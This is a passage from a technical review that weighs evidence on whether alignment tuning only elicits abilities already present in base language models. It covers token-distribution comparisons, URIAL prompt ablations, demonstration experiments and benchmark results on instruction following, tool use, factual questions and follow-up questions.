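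High agreement is also less remarkable than it seems, because much of any text is easy to predict from what precedes it. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which is tuned to write out long working before it answers, with a 1.5-billion-parameter base model. After the opening of an answer, the two models ranked the same token first at roughly 70% to 80% of positions. That is close to Lin and colleagues' 77.7%, but it does not show that the small model could do the large one's mathematics.

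People who hold the elicitation reading can accept all this and reply that a prompt supplies a suitable opening. Lin and colleagues point out that the base model can fluently complete the answer about the dog when given the words "Thank you for asking! The", and they designed URIAL to have a similar effect on any question. If a few words determine whether the model complies or refuses, it must already have been able to do either.

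This reply is well written, but it doesn't show whether the base model can tell which opening a question calls for. A fixed prompt can set a friendly tone for every question, but whether to refuse, ask for details or work something out step by step depends on the request. The base model has to write the answer itself before anyone can see how much help it needs.

### Letting the base model write most of the answer

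*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) repeated Lin and colleagues' comparison on larger models and found that base models were uncertain about the next token where their tuned versions chose a different one. On a set of school mathematics problems, when Llama-2-70B gave its most likely next token a probability below 0.1, its chat version chose a different token more than 90% of the time.

They used this uncertainty as a signal. A large base model writes the answer until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the model family. A much smaller tuned model then adds one word, and the base model continues. The small model supplies about a tenth of the tokens and also determines when the answer ends. The table gives average scores on eleven tests of mathematics, common sense, symbol manipulation and general knowledge, with no demonstrations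 in the prompt.

| Model family | Large base model alone | Small tuned model alone | Large base model with nudges | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In one test, the models had to join the last letters of several words. The large Gemma-2 base model solved 6.7% of these problems alone and the small tuned model 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%, more than the large tuned model's 82.0%. The small model can hardly have supplied the answers, since it solved so few problems alone. The large base model must have had most of the ability the task needed but been unable to use it alone, which strongly supports the elicitation reading.

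The results give less support to the idea that the shifted words are only stylistic. In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the question is how many are not. Llama-2-70B alone immediately answers 21. With nudges, it begins "Sure, I'd", a little later it gets "So, let's", and then it works through the steps and reaches the correct answer, 17. Here "So, let's" started the calculation, even though it looks like a pleasantry. A list of shifted words therefore can't show how much of the change was stylistic.

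Fei and colleagues' small model also chose each word based on the question and the answer so far. A prompt written in advance cannot do that, so their results show that the base model needs little help, but not that a fixed prompt provides what it needs.

### Comparing whole answers

The token method follows a single path through a single answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, sampled five complete answers per question instead. They used 434 short questions on disputed matters and 50 open-ended ones, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?" To compare two answers, they reduced each to its set of distinct word stems, $A$ and $B$, without common function words, and calculated the share of stems that both contained:

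$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Tuning made a model's answers more alike. On the disputed questions, two answers from the base Llama-2-7B to the same question had an average similarity of 0.17. The average was 0.23 with URIAL and 0.36 for the chat model. Length may explain part of the increase, since the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's, and long answers on the same subject are likely to share more of the subject's vocabulary.

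The chat model tended to present both sides in every answer, whereas the base model usually answered either yes or no, and could change sides from one attempt to the next. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different answers contain different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer contains several views. They also had GPT-4 rate how much of each base answer the chat model's answer covered. Base answers containing material that the chat model had left out were usually unhelpful, so tuning seems to have removed little of value, at least according to GPT-4's ratings.

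They then asked whether a prompt could get the base model to reproduce the chat model's answers. They changed the prompt in stages:

- URIAL's three questions, with the chat model's own answers in place of the original ones;
- demonstrations of how the chat model had answered similar questions;
- similar questions again, together with a summary by GPT-4 of the very answer that the base model was supposed to reproduce.

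Each stage brought the base model's answers closer to the chat model's. With the summaries, the best of the base model's five attempts had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's answer on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the disputed ones. The chat model's answers had similarities to one another of 0.34 and 0.36, respectively. GPT-4 also rated thirty of the base model's answers from each set, giving 1 for matching content and 2 for matching content and format. The average was 1.73 on the open-ended questions and 1.40 on the disputed ones. Lake and colleagues conclude that a tuned model's behaviour can be recovered from the base model without fine-tuning.

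That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The closest match required a summary of the target answer in the prompt, so the base model only had to write it up in the right manner. The comparison also favors the base model, because it compares the best of five attempts with an average over pairs of the chat model's answers. And counting shared words misses some differences in meaning. An answer that calls something a myth and one that says it is not a myth could get the same score, because the researchers probably removed "not" along with other function words.

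The earlier stages are better evidence because their prompts did not reveal the answer. When the prompt included the chat model's answers to other questions, the base model's answers moved noticeably closer to the chat model's. The demonstrations could have done this by conveying length, layout and a habit of giving both sides. But the ordinary URIAL prompt did less well here than in Lin and colleagues' study, where Llama-2-7B slightly outscored its chat version on helpfulness. On the disputed questions, GPT-4 gave the base model with this prompt 4.00 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.18 for depth, compared with 4.78 and 4.48 for the chat model. All the base models in this study had 7 billion parameters, and Lake and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently.

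### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers can use mathematics problems to check whether the changed tokens matter, because an answer is right or wrong regardless of its tone. Most of the recent token comparisons therefore use reasoning models.

In Li and colleagues' study, the shifted words again looked stylistic. "Wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" were common, mostly at the beginnings of sentences. Disagreement between a base model and an ordinary tuned model fell as the answer grew and then stayed low. But when the answer came from the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, disagreement with the small base model fell to about 20% of positions and then rose back to about 30%. Li and colleagues infer that reasoning is "not as superficial as instruction-following".

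The difference in size could have caused some of this, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on similar data to the large reasoning model, agreed closely with it from the start. A long text full of "wait" and "let me check" was evidently not enough to make the base model keep choosing such words.

How far a model moves from its base depends heavily on how developers train it. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics in two ways. One version imitated solutions written by a larger model, and the other used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. On average, tokens moved 10.6 places in the ranking for an imitating model and 0.98 for the reinforcement-learning model. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues'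 three categories to reasoning models and also finds that reinforcement learning changes the model less. This makes sense because reinforcement learning trains the model on text it wrote itself, while imitation trains it to reproduce another model's wording.

The reinforcement-learning model had fewer shifted tokens but improved more. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 13.0% to 55.7%, while the better of two models trained by imitation reached 52.0%. The number of shifted tokens is evidently a poor guide to how much a model's abilities have changed.

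The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, tested directly whether the few changed tokens matter. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and instead of ranks they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta'} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_\theta + p_{\theta'}),$$

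which takes account of the probabilities of all the candidate tokens and is zero when the two models agree exactly. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one trained version and more than 98% for another.

The team then swapped tokens between the models during generation. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers gradually restored the gain in accuracy, while inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers reduced its accuracy to the base model's level. Training changed only a few tokens, and the whole improvement depended on them. These tokens could not be identified by the word alone. "The" was one of the most frequent words at positions where the models differed sharply, although the models hardly differed at most of its occurrences.

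The training mostly redistributed probability among tokens that were already candidates in the base model, and seldom introduced new ones. This also gives some support to the elicitation reading, because the base model could already produce the better line of reasoning but often did not.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, avoid the problem of the shared text by having the base model write. Qwen3-0.6B worked through problems from six mathematics datasets. At each position, the researchers measured how low a probability an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the guide, gave to the base model's likely next tokens. The two models disagreed mainly in a few places, most often about 5% of the way into the answer. Words about planning the solution were about seven times as common in those places as in the text as a whole. When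 disagreement spiked, the guide wrote one token and the base model resumed.

| Model and source of help | Tokens from the guide | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one of 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Guide at random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Guide at the beginning only | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Guide at spikes of disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
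| Guide at spikes of disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Reasoning model of the base model's size | none | 43.4% | 64.1% |

Taking 4% of tokens from the guide, at the positions where the models disagreed most, improved the base model's results more than taking 25% at random positions. Shen and colleagues report that this closed 91% of the gap to the reasoning model of the same size, but they count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. By average accuracy, it closed only about half the gap. The guide also had over ten times as many parameters as the base model, so it may have contributed knowledge as well as direction. With 13% of its tokens from the guide, the base model did better than its own tuned version, which suggests that the guide did more than bring out what tuning brings out.

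The test is fairer when both models are the same size. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and an 8B reasoning model as the guide, the method again closed about 91% of the gap over eight attempts, but the guide had to generate about 20% of the tokens.

Harder problems seem to widen the difference between models slightly. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a base model with a reference model on mathematics at five levels of difficulty. The two models have the same first choice of token at 93.11% of positions at the easiest level and 90.79% at the hardest. In a 1,000-token answer, they would disagree at about 69 positions at the easiest level and about 92 at the hardest.

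## Experiments that change the prompt

Researchers also test what a base model uses in its prompt by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. If the model does just as well after they scramble part of the prompt, it was not relying on that part. They first tried this on classification tasks, where every answer is right or wrong, and later on the open-ended questions that people ask assistants.

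### Demonstrations with random labels

In a classification task, a model reads a text and picks a label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, showed models 16 example texts but replaced each correct label with one picked at random from the list $C$. For a new text $x$, they took the label to which the model gave the highest probability:

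$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid x_1, \tilde{y}_1, \dots, x_{16}, \tilde{y}_{16}, x),$$

where $\tilde{y}_1, \dots, \tilde{y}_{16}$ are the random labels. They also ran each model in reverse and took the label that made the text most probable.

They tested six models, five of them base models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used 26 datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six of them. Random labels lowered performance by no more than 5 points for almost all the models, though one would expect them to make the examples nearly useless. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions.

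Part of the explanation is that with two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so about eight of the 16 examples were still correct. But the researchers also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations. In classification it lost nearly 10 points, but still did better than with no demonstrations.

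Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Showing only the texts or only the labels was about as bad as showing no demonstrations, and sometimes worse. The models evidently used the demonstrations to infer the kind of text to expect, the available answers and the layout.

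Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned in pre-training how a favourable review relates to the word "positive", and that the demonstrations mostly helped them recognise the task, which is the elicitation reading applied to classification. They expected instructions to work the same way, by prompting a model to recover an ability it already has.

### Why the labels matter after all

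Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment and found that random labels do hurt. Accuracy changes only when a model's first choice changes, and its confidence can fall a long way before that happens. They therefore also measured how much probability the model gave to the correct label $y_i$ of each test text $x_i$:

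$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ \log P(y_i \mid \text{correct labels}, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid \text{random labels}, x_i) \big].$$

The experiments used models from the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families, all released in 2023, on nine tasks, with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. Llama-2-70B did worse with random labels on every task. The difference $\Delta$ ranged from 0.04 on a paraphrase task to 0.80 on sorting news stories by topic. If the logarithms are natural, 0.80 means the correct label was typically about 2.2 times as probable when the demonstrations had correct labels.

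Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the earlier study missed this. It did not measure probabilities, and it used only 16 demonstrations, while random labels do more harm as the number of demonstrations grows. Larger models also react more strongly to random labels, and GPT-3 was the only model in the earlier study with more than 20 billion parameters. On some tasks, the models may have performed so close to chance that random labels could hardly make them worse.

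They also tested whether a model can learn something new from demonstrations. Two of the researchers supplied private messages they had sent each other, which the pre-training text cannot have contained, and the models had to identify who wrote each one. Llama-2 did significantly better than chance, and it improved as the number of demonstrations grew. A model can therefore learn a new relationship from demonstrations, as well as use them to recognise a familiar one.

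The models gave more weight to demonstrations close to the question. When the demonstrations' labels contradicted what a model expected from pre-training, its performance levelled off before it had fully adopted the new rule. This limit matters for in-context alignment because a developer may want an assistant to behave in ways that are uncommon in pre-training text. A few demonstrations may shift a habit learned in pre-training without replacing it.

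Further training did not make models more sensitive to the labels. Min and colleagues tested one model that was not a base model. It had been further trained to use demonstrations, and its score fell by less than one point when the labels were random. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned versions of Falcon mostly reacted less to label changes than the base versions did. So ignoring part of a prompt isn't necessarily a weakness specific to base models.

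### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, changed the instructions instead of the labels. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Proper instructions described this task, for example as a question about whether "we are justified in saying" the second sentence. Misleading ones described a different task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant ones were remarks, such as that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for too long. If a model responds to the meaning of an instruction, it should do much better with the proper ones.

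Most of the models in this study were fine-tuned on a few examples. GPT-3, the exception, was given 16 examples in its prompt instead. It did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant instructions, and better with any of them than with none.

This is weaker evidence against understanding than it looks. Sixteen solved examples show what the task is, so GPT-3 may not have needed the instruction. Where the instruction and the examples conflicted, following the examples was reasonable. With no examples, GPT-3 did barely better than chance regardless of the instruction, so that version of the test could not show much either. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that such a result may reflect an inability to do the task rather than a failure to understand the instruction.

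The result for T0++, a tuned model with 11 billion parameters that could do the task without examples, is harder to dismiss. It was right 78% of the time both with one of the proper instructions and with the instruction "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the latter instruction would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. On average, though, T0++ did better with proper instructions than with any other kind.

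Individual words seemed to matter more than the meaning of the whole instruction. After training on 32 examples, ALBERT, a small language model, was 22.2 points more accurate when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant that. One tuned model learned faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog".

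Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* with crowd workers, who each began with a single test question so that they could not work out the task from earlier ones. When an irrelevant remark about Middle English separated the two sentences, people gave the answer expected for the original task 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 83% for T0++. People evidently default to the original task when given two sentences and a yes-or-no choice, so the same behavior in a model does not show that it misunderstands instructions.

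When given misleading instructions, people did what the instructions asked. T0++ and another instruction-tuned model, Flan-T5, often did the original task instead, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied widely between instructions. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it always answered a different question instead.

The comparison with people shows that even a tuned model may not follow an instruction as written. All four models were tuned, so we can't tell from it how base models would have done.

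### Taking the URIAL prompt apart

Changes to URIAL provide more direct evidence than classification, which is very different from answering people's questions. Huang and colleagues divided URIAL's prompt into the layout, the system prompt and the three demonstrations, and tried every combination on Llama-2 models of three sizes. GPT-4o rated the answers to 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests. The scores are out of 5, averaged over the six aspects described earlier.

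| Text supplied with the question | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, system prompt and demonstrations | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |
| Layout and demonstrations | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| System prompt and demonstrations | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| Demonstrations only | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Layout and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| System prompt only | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Layout only | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
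| Nothing | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |

The demonstrations mattered most. The 7B model's worst result with demonstrations, 4.19, beats the 70B model's best result without them, 3.81. The layout mattered least, but this comparison understates its importance, because Huang and colleagues removed only the Markdown symbols from the prompt with demonstrations. They kept the words "Query:" and "Answer:", which still marked where an answer should go.

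The 70B model's rating of 1.74 with only a system prompt comes mostly from how the researchers cut off its output. For 161 of the 200 requests, the model wrote "Query:" again instead of answering. The researchers discarded everything from that word onwards, which left nothing to rate.

The separate ratings show that demonstrations improved engagement and depth more than clarity and factuality. With the layout and system prompt in place, adding demonstrations raised the 70B model's engagement score from 3.23 to 4.94 and its depth score from 2.66 to 4.33. Clarity rose only from 4.58 to 4.96 and factuality from 4.15 to 4.79, while the average answer grew from 94 words to 175. Even without demonstrations, the model wrote short answers that GPT-4o rated as clear and mostly correct, and the demonstrations made them longer and friendlier. The scores therefore don't show that a 7B model with demonstrations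 understands requests better than a 70B model without them.

The system prompt had its own effect, mainly on safety. In prompts without the Markdown symbols, adding it to the demonstrations raised the 7B model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered its helpfulness score from 4.36 to 4.25. The demonstrations were the same in both cases, so the model must have responded to the written rules. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports no clear effect of URIAL's rules on MT-Bench scores, but MT-Bench has no category for harmful requests, where the rules would matter most.

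### Demonstrations with GPT-4's answers

Huang and colleagues then kept URIAL's three questions but replaced the answers with GPT-4's. They tried this with two layouts and two system prompts, which gave four comparisons for each model. The change lowered the 7B model's average by 0.35 to 0.47 points and the 13B model's by 0.10 to 0.18. For the 70B model, it raised the average in three of the four comparisons, though by at most 0.07.

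Most of the loss was in safety. With URIAL's layout and system prompt, the 13B model's safety score fell from 4.95 to 3.84, while its average on the other five aspects rose slightly, from 4.36 to 4.39. The 7B model's safety score fell from 4.97 to 3.50. Its average on the other aspects also fell, from 4.04 to 3.90, as its answers grew from 212 words to 406.

This is partly because GPT-4's answer about torturing a friend doesn't include a refusal. With this demonstration in the prompt, 32 of the 7B model's 100 answers to harmful requests got the lowest possible safety score, as did 21 of the 13B model's. Adding a refusal cut these numbers to 23 and 11.

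The 70B model scored 4.92 for safety even without the added refusal. It may have inferred from GPT-4's answer that one should not help with such a request, and applied this to other harmful requests. It may also have relied on the system prompt, which forbids harmful content. In either case the largest model did more than copy, so results from a small model can be a poor guide to how a larger one responds to the same prompt.

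### Answers to the wrong questions

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* extends the random-label experiment to open-ended questions by pairing questions with answers to other questions. In one version, the researchers moved each answer to the next question, so a question about renewable energy might be followed by instructions for deep-frying a turkey. In others, they gave each question a random answer from the same domain (a coding answer for a coding question) or from a different one.

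One experiment tested two base models from 2024, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, with URIAL's three demonstrations and with three more added. The scores are for the first turn of MT-Bench, out of 10.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral, 3 | Llama, 3 | Mistral, 6 | Llama, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |
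| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers moved to the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same domain | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from another domain | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |

With three demonstrations, the answers alone worked almost as well as complete question-answer pairs. This favours the imitation reading, since answers without questions can show a model how an assistant writes but not how an answer depends on a request. However, the model still had to fit its reply to a new question. If it did not learn to do that from the demonstrations, it must have learned it in pre-training, as the elicitation reading holds.

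With six demonstrations, complete question-and-answer pairs had a clearer advantage over answers alone, 7.81 to 6.98 for Llama. Some of this may be because the researchers chose the extra three by searching for examples that raised the MT-Bench score when the question and answer matched, which favoured the complete pairs.

Pairing the demonstration answers with the wrong questions cut Mistral's score from 6.99 to 5.04 with three demonstrations, and Llama's from 7.81 to 2.13 with six, where the lowest possible score is 1. The prompt still contained the same answers in the same style, so the models must have been using how each answer related to its question, not just the style of the answers.

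It is less clear what they did with that information. A model might copy the mismatch, because no answer in the text so far has addressed the question before it. The imitation reading predicts this for demonstrations with the wrong content, and such copying would count against the elicitation reading. But to copy the mismatch, a model must detect that advice on frying a turkey does not answer a question about energy, which takes some understanding of the question. The score alone doesn't show whether the model wrote a good answer to some other question or nonsense, so someone would have to read the outputs to find out.

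Min and colleagues had guessed that correct answers might also be unnecessary in open-ended tasks. This result counts against that guess, at least for these two models. One likely reason for the difference is that a wrong label is still a possible answer to the question, while turkey-frying instructions don't address a question about energy.

The researchers concluded that the style of the answers matters more than their content. The results with three demonstrations are consistent with this, because random answers from the same domain did much less harm than answers from another domain, which also differed in style. But with six demonstrations, Llama scored far worse when the answers were shifted by one place (2.13) than when they came from another domain (4.36), while Mistral showed the opposite pattern. Each score is also based on only 80 questions, so these data do not firmly establish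 whether style or content matters more.

A tuned version of Mistral showed much the same pattern. It scored 7.92 with no demonstrations, 7.58 with correct pairs, 6.09 with answers shifted to different questions, and 5.69 with answers from another domain. Questions without answers lowered its score to 4.29, because it sometimes tried to answer all of them. Tuning made the model somewhat more resistant to bad demonstrations, but it still followed them to a degree, so a model that is misled by them may still have learned to follow instructions.

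### How the model picks each token

In this test, Mistral scored 6.52 with no demonstrations at all, which is surprisingly good for a model that is supposed to ramble or invent more questions. The reason seems to lie in the decoding settings, which determine how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. One of them is the temperature $T$. The model gives every candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

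$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens with the probabilities the model learned. Lower temperatures give more weight to the most likely tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the top one. The repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A value of 1 means no penalty.

Lin and colleagues' code for URIAL uses a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. MT-Bench's standard settings have no repetition penalty and vary the temperature by topic. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that with URIAL's settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without demonstrations and 7.00 with URIAL (the 6.61 differs slightly from the 6.52 above because GPT-4's ratings vary between runs). The bare model's score depended heavily on the temperature. With URIAL, the settings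 mattered much less, although a temperature of 1 with no limit on unlikely tokens lowered the score. The settings hardly affected the tuned model.

This is some of the most direct support for the elicitation reading, because a temperature setting gives the model no style to copy and no information about what an assistant is. The base model must already have given suitable tokens the highest probability much of the time. Random sampling occasionally picks an unlikely token, and a single one may be enough to turn an answer into a list of further questions. On this view, tuning works partly by making such tokens so improbable that random sampling rarely picks them.

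Good settings did not help every base model this much. Huang and colleagues also picked the most likely token each time, yet Llama-2 scored only about 2 out of 5 when its prompt contained just the question. The repetition penalty may explain the difference, or Mistral may be the better model.

MT-Bench may also have understated the gap between the bare model and URIAL. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a model judge to compare answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a strong tuned model, and applies a correction that reduces the advantage of longer answers. Mistral won 2.92% of these comparisons with no demonstrations and 8.22% with URIAL.

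## Tests with exact constraints, follow-up questions, tools and facts

URIAL's demonstrations each answer a single general question. None of them keeps to a word limit, replies to a follow-up question or calls a tool, so a base model that does these things with URIAL in its prompt can't have copied them from the demonstrations. The elicitation reading, but not the imitation reading, therefore predicts results close to a tuned model's. A pleasant manner also affects these results less than it affects ratings, because a program or an answer key does much of the scoring.

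Huang and colleagues ran four such tests on Llama-2. They gave the base models each task alone, with URIAL, or with the prompt that had received the highest ratings for that model size in their earlier experiments. For comparison, they used Meta's chat models and two sets of models they tuned themselves, one on LIMA (the 1,000 examples of Zhou and colleagues) and the other on Alpaca (about 56,000 examples generated by GPT-4). To save computing power, they compressed the 70B model to 4 bits per weight and tuned their own models by training only a small number of added weights, so these models' scores may be somewhat low.

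### Constraints that a program can check

The table gives the average of IFEval's four percentages.

| Llama-2 version | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, task only | 26.5 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| Base model, URIAL | 20.6 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Base model, best-rated prompt | 18.7 | 22.6 | 33.9 |
| Tuned on LIMA | 21.3 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Tuned on Alpaca | 27.4 | 35.6 | 43.5 |
| Chat model | 41.5 | 44.3 | 45.5 |

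URIAL lowered the IFEval scores of the 7B and 13B base models and barely changed the 70B model's score. Even with its highest-rated prompt, the 70B base model scored 33.9, well below the 7B chat model. For the 7B and 13B models, the highest-rated prompts gave lower IFEval scores than URIAL did, so a prompt can make answers more appealing without making them follow instructions better.

The bare 7B model's score of 26.5 is surprisingly high, since the model mostly rambled when Huang and colleagues gave it questions without a prompt. But IFEval checks only whether the text meets the constraint, not whether it answers the request. Rambling text easily passes a check for minimum length, and a model that repeats the request will reproduce any keyword the request requires. Some of the bare model's passes were probably accidental in this way, and URIAL's tidier answers would miss them. The drop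 from 26.5 to 20.6 is therefore weak evidence that URIAL made the model worse at following instructions. The gap between URIAL and the chat model is harder to attribute to accidental passes.

URIAL's greetings and closing remarks don't explain that gap either, because most of the failures in its answers were in the body of the text. Loose scoring doesn't penalize added greetings and remarks, so it should have passed many more answers if these were the main problem. For the 7B model with URIAL, the share of prompts with every instruction followed rose only from 14.2% under strict scoring to 17.6% under loose scoring. The chat model's share rose from 29.8% to 40.5%.

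The LIMA models scored within a point of URIAL at every size. Unchanged weights therefore can't be the whole cause of the weakness, since training on a thousand carefully chosen answers produced it too. Models trained on the much larger Alpaca set scored higher, and the 70B one came within two points of the chat model.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) similarly found that training on a small, well-chosen part of a dataset improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but that the full dataset worked better for IFEval. The paper infers that following instructions depends more on covering enough cases than on the quality of each example. This would explain URIAL's low scores, since its three demonstrations cover hardly any of IFEval's constraints. It also fits poorly with the elicitation reading, according to which the model should need only a hint that it is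 supposed to comply.

### Tool use

T-Eval splits the use of software tools into six parts and scores each out of 100. Huang and colleagues used only 100 samples from it. These are the results for the 70B models.

| Part of the test | Base, URIAL | Base, best-rated prompt | Tuned on Alpaca | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 42.2 | 90.7 | 98.7 | 39.5 |
| Planning | 41.0 | 52.3 | 69.9 | 55.8 |
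| Reasoning | 47.6 | 44.5 | 11.2 | 35.3 |
| Retrieval | 68.0 | 58.5 | 2.5 | 39.5 |
| Understanding | 31.2 | 42.7 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Review | 51.5 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 66.0 |
| Overall | 46.9 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

The base model did better than the chat model with either prompt, although the demonstrations were about renewable energy, a thieving friend and a deep-fried turkey. Most of what it needed must have come from pre-training and the task description. This result clearly supports the elicitation reading, because no demonstration showed what the test required.

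The size of the lead is less certain. About half of the 16.6-point difference between the best-rated prompt and the chat model comes from the instruction-following part, where scores were very sensitive to layout. When Huang and colleagues removed the Markdown symbols from the 7B model's prompt, its score on that part rose from 4.1 to 31.9. Switching the 13B model's prompt from Markdown to ChatML cut its score from 75.5 to 22.0. Scores this sensitive to punctuation probably depend on whether the output has the exact form that the scoring program expects. The Alpaca model's scores of 98.7 on one part and 2.5 on another also suggest this.

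With the instruction-following part excluded, the 70B base model with the best-rated prompt still averaged 51.4, compared with 41.7 for the chat model. The 13B base model scored 45.5 with URIAL and 35.7 with its best-rated prompt, compared with 39.8 for its chat version. The 7B base model did no better than its chat version with either prompt.

### Factual questions

To test factual knowledge, Huang and colleagues used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and counted an answer as correct if its first sentence contained the right fact.

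| Llama-2 version | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, task only | 30.7 | 36.3 | 42.2 |
| Base model, URIAL | 27.5 | 30.2 | 34.3 |
| Base model, best-rated prompt | 17.8 | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| Tuned on LIMA | 18.2 | 22.7 | 34.0 |
| Tuned on Alpaca | 20.3 | 22.0 | 32.0 |
| Chat model | 18.6 | 21.8 | 29.4 |
| Chat model with system prompt | 10.2 | 15.8 | 18.0 |

The bare base model scored highest at every size, and prompting usually lowered its score less than tuning did. Huang and colleagues conclude that making a model behave as an assistant, whether by prompting or tuning, can reduce its ability to use its knowledge.

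However, the scoring method may account for much of the loss. Adding a system prompt to the 70B chat model cut its score from 29.4 to 18.0 without changing its weights, so that drop did not come from lost knowledge. The model more likely opened with a greeting or a caveat and gave the fact after the first sentence, too late to be scored. The bare base model does not open this way, and rambling after the first sentence did not lower its score. On both readings the facts come from pre-training, so the test does little to decide between them.

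### Follow-up questions

MT-Bench also relies on a model judge, but its second turn requires answering a follow-up question, which URIAL's examples do not demonstrate. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* compares nine base models prompted with URIAL against their tuned versions. The table shows six of the pairs, with scores out of 10. One of the nine base models is GPT-4-Base, the model underlying GPT-4. OpenAI gave the researchers access to GPT-4-Base through a programme for outside research.

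| Base model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 7.14 | 8.78 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

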